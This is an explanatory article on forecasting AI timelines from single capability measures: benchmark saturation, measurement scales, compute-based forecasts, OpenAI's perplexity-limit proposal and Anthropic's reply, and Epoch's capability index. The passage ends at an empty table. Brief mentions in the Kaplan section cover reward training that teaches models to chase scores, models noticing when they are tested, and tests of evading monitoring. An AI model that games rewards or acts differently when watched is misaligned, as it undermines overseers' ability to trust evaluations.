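# Forecasting AI timelines from a single measure of capability

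## How a single number is turned into a forecast date

An AI timelines forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a particular thing, such as a software engineer's entire job or any intellectual work that people can do. Some forecasters ask experts for their dates. Others extrapolate from past progress, and many of these use a scalar measure, which is a single number that represents how capable an AI system is. They plot the number for models released over several years, draw a line through the points and extend it. The forecast is the date when the line reaches a level they have chosen.

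### The procedure

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the core of the method as selecting an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for the date at which it crosses a threshold. Written out in full, there is a little more to do. The forecaster defines the event, chooses a measure, fits a trend to its past values, chooses a threshold (the value of the measure at which, in the forecaster's view, the event occurs) and solves for the date. If the measure rises by a steady amount each year, the last step is one division:

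years to wait = (threshold − current value) ÷ gain per year

If an AI system scores 40 on some measure and gains 10 points a year, it will reach 90 in five years. When a measure grows exponentially, the forecaster counts doublings instead. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) does this with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the figure had been doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, it would take about eleven months, or 1.7 doublings, to reach a 40-hour working week, and two more doublings to reach a working month of 160 hours. Lee therefore expected models to complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028, if the pace held.

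Lee's event is itself a task length, so it is also the threshold. Most people want a date for something else, such as a change in the job market or the arrival of AI that can do AI research, so someone has to decide which value of the measure corresponds to that event.

Besides the arithmetic, Costa requires an event defined precisely enough to check, observations that are comparable with one another, and error bars that allow for changes in the test as well as in the models. The forecaster also needs a variable for the horizontal axis. Costa wanted to forecast capability from training compute, but only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both a public compute estimate and a time horizon. Release dates have no such gaps, which is one reason so many forecasts plot capability against release date.

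### Why forecasters want one number

Most of the data comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In practice, a forecaster can't follow even a good benchmark for ten years, because models get close to the maximum score before then and the benchmark can no longer measure their progress.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from genetics to international law, is the standard example. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020 (guessing would earn 25%), and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two scores rises about 14 points a year and reaches 100% in 2024. Instead, scores crept up to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A forecaster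 who had only the scores from 2023 onward might conclude that AI progress had nearly stopped.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes saturation to the mix of questions in a test. Leading models master the easy questions early, and as they improve, fewer questions remain that one model gets right and another gets wrong. The research group Epoch AI points out that the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. A test therefore distinguishes models only while their scores are in the middle of the scale, and models soon improve beyond that range.

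In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how saturated 60 text benchmarks were. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's expected statistical error to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and near 0 when it is large. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

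The count of 29 is sensitive to how the study treats test size. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the top model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%, using 100 effective questions gives an expected error of about 4 points and an index of 0.78, so the test counts as highly saturated. Using all 10,000 gives an error of 0.4 points and an index of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full question counts, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study can therefore be trusted on which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the share it counts as saturated depends a good deal on the choice of cutoff.

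Recent cases suggest that a test can stay useful for only a very short time. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* introduced a set of unfamiliar games without instructions in March 2026, when people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own written notes forward through a game, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. A forecaster plotting this model has to choose between two values 37 points apart. FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, stayed useful a little longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in October 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% for the newer model eleven months later, on a revised version of the test.

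Forecasters usually fit the trend to frontier models, those among the most capable at the time of their release, because a small, cheap model that comes out late lowers the trend line but isn't evidence about the limit of what AI can do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on one Epoch AI index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. But a year or two of closely spaced points is weak evidence for a date a decade away, and a longer series, from GPT-2 to the present, has to combine several generations of tests.

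Forecasters cannot simply continue an old test's series with scores from a harder successor. Costa compared MMLU with its successor, MMLU-Pro, on six models that had taken both. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean equal gains on both tests. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages, but 0.98 after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Whether the two tests' scores rise at about the same rate therefore depends on the scale used, and six models are too few to settle the matter.

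Forecasters therefore want a single measure that stays useful for longer than any one test. One option is a capability index, a number computed from scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, for example, combined about 40 benchmarks to rank some 200 models on a single scale. Another option is to use tasks whose difficulty has a natural unit, such as the hours they take a person.

### What kind of scale the number sits on

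Whether a series of numbers can be extrapolated depends on what the gaps between the numbers represent, as well as on the length of the series. The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorted scales by what one may legitimately do with their values.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. In a race, second place comes before third whether the runners finished a second or a minute apart. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, which puts zero elsewhere, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has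 a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

Extending a straight line requires at least an interval scale. Suppose the best models score 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, and the event is expected at a score of 50. The line reaches 50 in year 5. If the scores are only ordinal, any rescaling that preserves their order is equally valid, so we could square them to get 100, 400 and 900, with a threshold of 2,500. A straight line fitted to these values reaches the threshold shortly after year 7, two years later than before, although the models and their ranking are unchanged. The squared scores also curve upward, so a reader of the chart might conclude that progress is speeding up. A forecaster who prefers one of the two dates needs a reason to prefer the units that produced it.

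### Two skills and one average

Even with good units, a forecast based on an average can be wrong. Suppose a job depends on two skills, A and B, both measured on an interval scale without a ceiling. AI systems score 40 on each, and the job requires 90 on both. Their score on A rises by 30 points a year and their score on B by 6. A forecaster who tracks only the average, which rises by 18 points a year, expects AI to be able to do the job in 50 ÷ 18 = 2.8 years.

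| Years from now | Skill A | Skill B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.7 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| 2.8 | 123 | 57 | 90 |
| 8.3 | 290 | 90 | 190 |

When the average reaches 90, B is only at 57, so AI still can't do the job. B takes 8.3 years to reach the level the job requires, which makes the forecast five and a half years too early even though the data, the fit and the division are all correct.

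A higher threshold of 190 would have given the right date here, but the right threshold depends on how fast B improves, which the average doesn't show. If B gained 12 points a year instead of 6, AI could do the job after 4.2 years, when the average would be about 128. A ceiling on the scale would also change the forecast. If scores could not exceed 100, A would reach that limit after two years and the average would reach 90 after 6.7 years, which is still too early.

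The average would give the right date if both skills gained 18 points a year, because all three lines would then cross 90 together. It would also give the right date for a job in which a surplus of A can fully make up for a lack of B.

There is reason to expect that some AI skills will not improve together, though this is an empirical question. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR informally divides progress into two types. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge, loosely selected body of data, improves performance on all sorts of tasks. Post-training targets particular kinds of problem, because building practice environments for every kind would cost too much. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra are uneven, which fits this division. The model has saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, but it scores 37.1% on the science benchmark GeneBench Pro and 41.4% on AutomationBench,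 a test of professional work. Because the tests differ in difficulty, these scores cannot show how far apart the underlying skills are or whether the gap is growing.

### Three questions for the forecaster

Anyone who reads a date off a single trend has taken a position on three questions, whether or not the forecast mentions them.

Anson Ho and colleagues, who built one such measure, write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they used one mainly because it was the simplest thing to try. Still, scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether this is because of some underlying general ability or just because AI companies work on every domain at once, with separate training data for each. The difference matters to forecasters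 because, in the second case, the skills could stop improving together as soon as the companies changed their priorities.

The forecast in the two-skill example treats equal steps in the score as equal progress, so the climb from 80 to 90 counts as no harder, and no more significant, than the climb from 40 to 50. Physics justifies treating the steps on a thermometer as equal, but a forecaster needs some other justification for doing the same with a measure of AI capability.

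A model may reach the threshold before the forecast event has happened. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that AGI had arrived. It maintained this after the 99.9% score, arguing that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and much of the world does not. In computer security, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Earlier exposure to the older vulnerabilities may explain the difference, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, a forecaster who had set the threshold at a perfect score on the original test would have concluded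 in September 2026 that the event had happened.

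## Choosing a scale: computing power and text prediction

Training an AI model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, and that number has no upper limit. A forecaster who tracks computing power can therefore put GPT-2 and the newest models on the same scale, and never has to replace a saturated test. Computation is also measured on a ratio scale, so a forecaster can meaningfully say that one model took ten times as much computation to train as another. The threshold is difficult to set, because the forecaster has to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that nobody has built yet.

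### Biological anchors

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain. The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she based the threshold for this on biology.

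The calculation begins with the brain, which Cotra put at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, give or take a few orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The next step is to get from a speed to a training requirement. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs some 10²⁴ operations on its way to adulthood, only ten times as many as the training of GPT-3 took. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, because AI models need far more examples than a child does. Several other anchors assumed an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and estimated the cost of training it:

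operations = operations per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

In round numbers, a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and trains on 10¹⁴ examples of one second each needs 10³⁰ operations. If it can learn only from the outcomes of hour-long tasks, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation, and the total is about 4 × 10³³. With year-long tasks, the total is about 3 × 10³⁷. The largest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average.

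On the supply side, three trends multiply together. Companies spend more on each training run, each dollar buys more operations, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The forecast date is the year when a developer can first afford the required computing power. Cotra had a range of requirements, so she got a range of dates. In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the odds as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

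### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute. Suppose a new training method needs a third as many operations as last year's to produce an equally good model. A run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method then counts as 3 × 10²⁵ in last year's units. Unlike raw computation, effective compute is an estimate, because the factor of three comes from comparing models.

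In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model so that AI sped up AI research as it took over more of the work. This moved the median date about ten years earlier, to 2043. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecast without a comparison to the brain. He counted about half an order of magnitude a year from bigger training runs and another half from better algorithms, which together make a factor of ten a year. He also added gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason at length before it answers.

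Aschenbrenner set his threshold by analogy with school, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. That advance had taken four years, so he reasoned that another four should bring a similar one and, with it, AGI by 2027. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that grade levels work as a measure only if the distance from preschool to high school lies along a single dimension. The objection applies to his step from compute to ability, not to his compute estimates. He must assume that the next ten-thousandfold increase in compute will improve ability as much as the last one did.

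### How the compute forecasts have fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, draws on a report card that John Crox published in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, with computation contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but did not account for companies also running their training for longer. They made a large error on algorithms, expecting an improvement of about 30% a year when the actual improvement was about 200%.

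A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. It starts from GPT-3 in 2020, sets the threshold twelve orders of magnitude higher (roughly the gap in Cotra's report), and assumes constant growth.

| Rates used | Computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
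| Computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she assumed growth would slow in later decades. Still, the pattern matches Crox's result that Davidson's full model gives 2030 with the measured rates.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a single study of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that a 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer operations than a 2012 model to do equally well on the same test, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research suggested instead that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where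 researchers have already found the simplest improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least work, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that the effort had gone into the wrong parts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether, partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach has appeared so far. The closest was the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, which changed a quantity Cotra wasn't tracking.

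Crox could score the growth rates, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether the anchors put the threshold in the right place. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2050s implausible because most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A corrected model that agrees with current opinion is only weak confirmation when both rest on the same trends. Fast growth makes the threshold matter less. If the requirement is set a thousand times too high, the forecast date is more than five years late at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about three years late at 10.7-fold. Aschenbrenner's tenfold rate was close to the measured one, but his date is still a year away.

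### Loss and perplexity

A forecaster can also skip the operations and measure how well the trained model predicts text. During pretraining, a model sees a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Loss measures how badly it does on text that it did not train on. Suppose the four tokens that actually came next had received probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is the average of −ln p:

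(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 = 1.15

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 3.16 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 would have a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.24. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

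Loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that each tenfold increase in computation lowered loss by about 11%, provided that the model and its data grew in step. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, which helps explain why the curve is so smooth. A model learns thousands of small patterns at different times, and averaging hides the individual jumps.

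Scores on particular tasks are not smoothed the way the loss is. If a single mistake ruins a 20-step proof, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 1% of such proofs. At 90% it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36% and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to complete proofs. A rare skill also barely affects the loss. If one token in 10,000 depends on some piece of mathematics, and the model's probability for the right token goes from 1% to 99% in those cases, the loss falls by less than 0.0005. A forecaster can therefore predict next year's loss fairly well from next year's computation and still not know what the model will be able to do.

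### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

AI companies have tracked loss for years but mostly kept the figures private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such figures to set shared limits. The loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave the right token has risen from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at a loss of 0.76.

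Pachocki matches levels of loss with abilities. Fluent conversation appeared at a loss of 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. Forecasters therefore face the threshold problem again, since loss may be a good scale, but people have matched its levels with abilities only after models reached them.

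Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, because they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit. At the first limit, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or give a date.

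Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and training and test data differ between companies. For example, OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase, which is a poor test of older models trained on little code. No one knows the floor, which is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss; if it is 0.3, the same step removes 15%. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near the floor to mean large gains in intelligence, so the same improvement in perplexity would not always mean the same gain in ability.

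The way a company splits text into tokens also affects a model's loss per token. If the model's total loss on a passage is 80, its loss per token is 0.80 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.89 when it is split into 90 longer ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in how text is split between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

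Mowshowitz also notes that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the models clearly got much better over those almost three years. Extrapolating from that trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, and the reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a loss of about 0.902. At that pace, the loss would take roughly half a century to fall from o3's level to 0.69. By November 2026 OpenAI had achieved two-thirds of that reduction, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

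### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, the scaling researcher who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, is markedly better than Anthropic's best public model. A forecaster who plots only released models is therefore using out-of-date data.

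Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. To show how much this matters, Kaplan set loss beside Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The Japanese site behind oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
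|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so the Claude losses can't go in the same column. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger.

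These numbers count against perplexity as a measure of what a finished model can do. They count less against Pachocki's claim that pretraining creates abilities and later training only draws them out. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 went through the long reasoning stage, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. On Pachocki's view, o3 shows how much ability was already latent in a model like GPT-4o. The figures aren't enough to test that view, because nobody has published the results of applying the same reinforcement learning to models with a range of losses. But a forecaster wants to know when an ability will be usable, and o3 shows that usable abilities can improve a great deal after pretraining in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

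Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game, since developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they set up training or format the test. This matters more when a company's permission to continue depends on the loss than when the loss is only a research tool.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In support, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that misalignment scores in Anthropic's automated tests fall as the pretrained model gets bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan grants that the larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which might account for some of the improvement. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability indexes,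 direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research.

### When the computation is smaller than it looks

The loss curve came with a disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov cautions in the same thread that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still exceed that figure, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

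Regulators had relied on the same link between computation and ability as the forecasters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the link appealed to governments because they could track chips and electricity use and predict roughly what a training run would produce. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, now says that computation is a poorer guide to the pace of progress at the frontier than outsiders assume. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

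Forecasters who overestimate computation will underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose they correctly estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, but overestimate the latest models' computation by a factor of ten. Over the six years since GPT-3, that error amounts to a factor of about 1.5 a year. The true annual growth is then about 2.4-fold from computation and 4.4-fold from algorithms, instead of 3.6-fold and 3.0-fold. The forecast date stays the same as long as both trends continue. But if a shortage of chips or power stopped the growth in computation when effective compute still had to grow by three orders of magnitude, the remaining wait would be 4.7 years instead of 6.3.

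That calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of computing power. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computers, so a shortage of computers would slow both trends. McCandlish still regards computation as an important foundation of AI research, but he also expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. A forecaster who extrapolates effective compute therefore needs to estimate how fast algorithms will improve, and a company's chip purchases are only partial evidence of that.

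## Choosing a scale: an index built from many benchmarks

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the later stages of training add to a model. A capability index includes those gains because it combines the scores of finished models on many benchmarks.

### Averaging the scores

The obvious way to combine scores is to average them, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category count for 25% each. The coding share is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), in which models change the code of open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), in which they complete tasks through a command line. The firm runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, and anyone with the scores can check the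 arithmetic.

The weights are a matter of judgement, though, and changing them can change which model comes first. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. In that version of the index, 4.3, Terminal-Bench 4.0 also counted for 10%, and Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 59.1% on it and Fable 52.0%. If the tie was exact (the published totals are whole numbers), raising the test's weight to 20% and shrinking the others in proportion would have put Astra ahead by 0.8 points, while dropping the test would have put Fable ahead by the same margin. How much command-line work should count depends on what someone wants the model for.

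A bigger problem with averages for forecasters is that the tests saturate and Artificial Analysis has to replace them. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave index scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same three models score 51, 50 and 47 on version 4.3 because its tests are harder. A forecaster who joined the two series would see the best score fall from 61 in July to 53 in September, even though the best model had improved. To make the scores comparable, Artificial Analysis would have to retest old models on the new version, and the oldest would get almost everything wrong.

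### Putting models and tests on one scale

Scores on different benchmarks, like marks from different exams, aren't comparable, because one test may be harder than another. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, deals with this by estimating students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind adapted it to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

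The method rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The slope α_b, which statisticians call discrimination, sets how sharply the score rises with capability. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that converts any gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues chose this curve, known as a link function, mainly for simplicity.

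On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 units above the difficulty scores 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and one 1 unit below it scores 1 ÷ (1 + e¹), or 27%. Saturation also follows from the equation, since a model 6 units above the difficulty scores 99.8% and one 8 units above it scores 99.97%.

Solving the same equation for the gap converts scores into positions on the scale. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1.

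| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Y's 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2. Y scores 27% on the hard test, so the hard test must be 1 unit above Y, at 3. Z scores 73% on the hard test, which puts Z 1 unit above that test, at 4. X and Z have never taken the same test, but because Y took both tests, we can calculate that Z is 4 units ahead of X.

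Epoch AI's data include many models that, like Y, link an easy test to a hard one. GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 1, these scores would make FrontierMath 2.7 units more difficult. An estimate based on a single link is unreliable because it depends so heavily on one model's scores. If Y had scored 20% on the hard test instead of 27%, the test's estimated difficulty would rise to 3.4, and Z would be rated 0.4 units higher although its own result hadn't changed. The method therefore needs many models that have taken both easy and hard tests.

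Slopes differ a good deal in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI, both of which have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

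A steep test like ARC-AGI better separates models of similar ability but saturates sooner. The best models have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year. At that pace they would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in 11 months, and on WeirdML in two and a half years.

### Fitting the equation to a mostly empty table

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The average model had scores on seven or eight benchmarks, and the researchers left out any model with three or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own test runs and the rest from outside sources. The ECI now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

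The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so the fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts the scores from these values, then keeps adjusting them until the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores is as small as possible. This takes a few seconds. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that capability rises in a straight line over time.

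Least squares alone can produce absurd values. If a model's only result is a perfect score, the error keeps shrinking as its estimated capability grows, so the best fit is infinity. Ho and colleagues prevented this with regularization, which means adding a penalty for large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula from the index's earlier version:

penalty = 0.1 ÷ (M + 2B − 2) × (the sum of every C², D² and α²)

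With M = 179 models and B = 38 benchmarks, the multiplier is 0.1 ÷ 253, or about 0.0004. A model whose only result is a perfect score on a test of difficulty 0 and slope 1 then gets a capability estimate of about 3.3 instead of infinity. The penalty has little effect on a model with many ordinary results. Raising such a model's estimate from 2 to 3 adds 0.002 to the penalty, as much as an error of 4.4 percentage points in one predicted score would add to the fitting error.

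Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. The method replaces the penalty with prior assumptions about those values, and it estimates separately how noisy each benchmark is. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress.

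Scores outside the middle range are less informative. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, but a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 2, so a few faulty questions affect the estimate far more when a test is nearly saturated. On the hardest benchmarks, almost all scores are close to zero, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates their difficulty.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

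If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, and someone has to choose them, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 15% difference between these scores depends on the choice of anchors, so it doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

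Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original units. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one original unit is about 24 points. Current ECI values come from a different fitting method and newer data, so comparing them with the converted scores can help check how stable the estimates are.

| Model | Original units | Converted to ECI points | ECI, September 2026 |
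|---|---|---|---|
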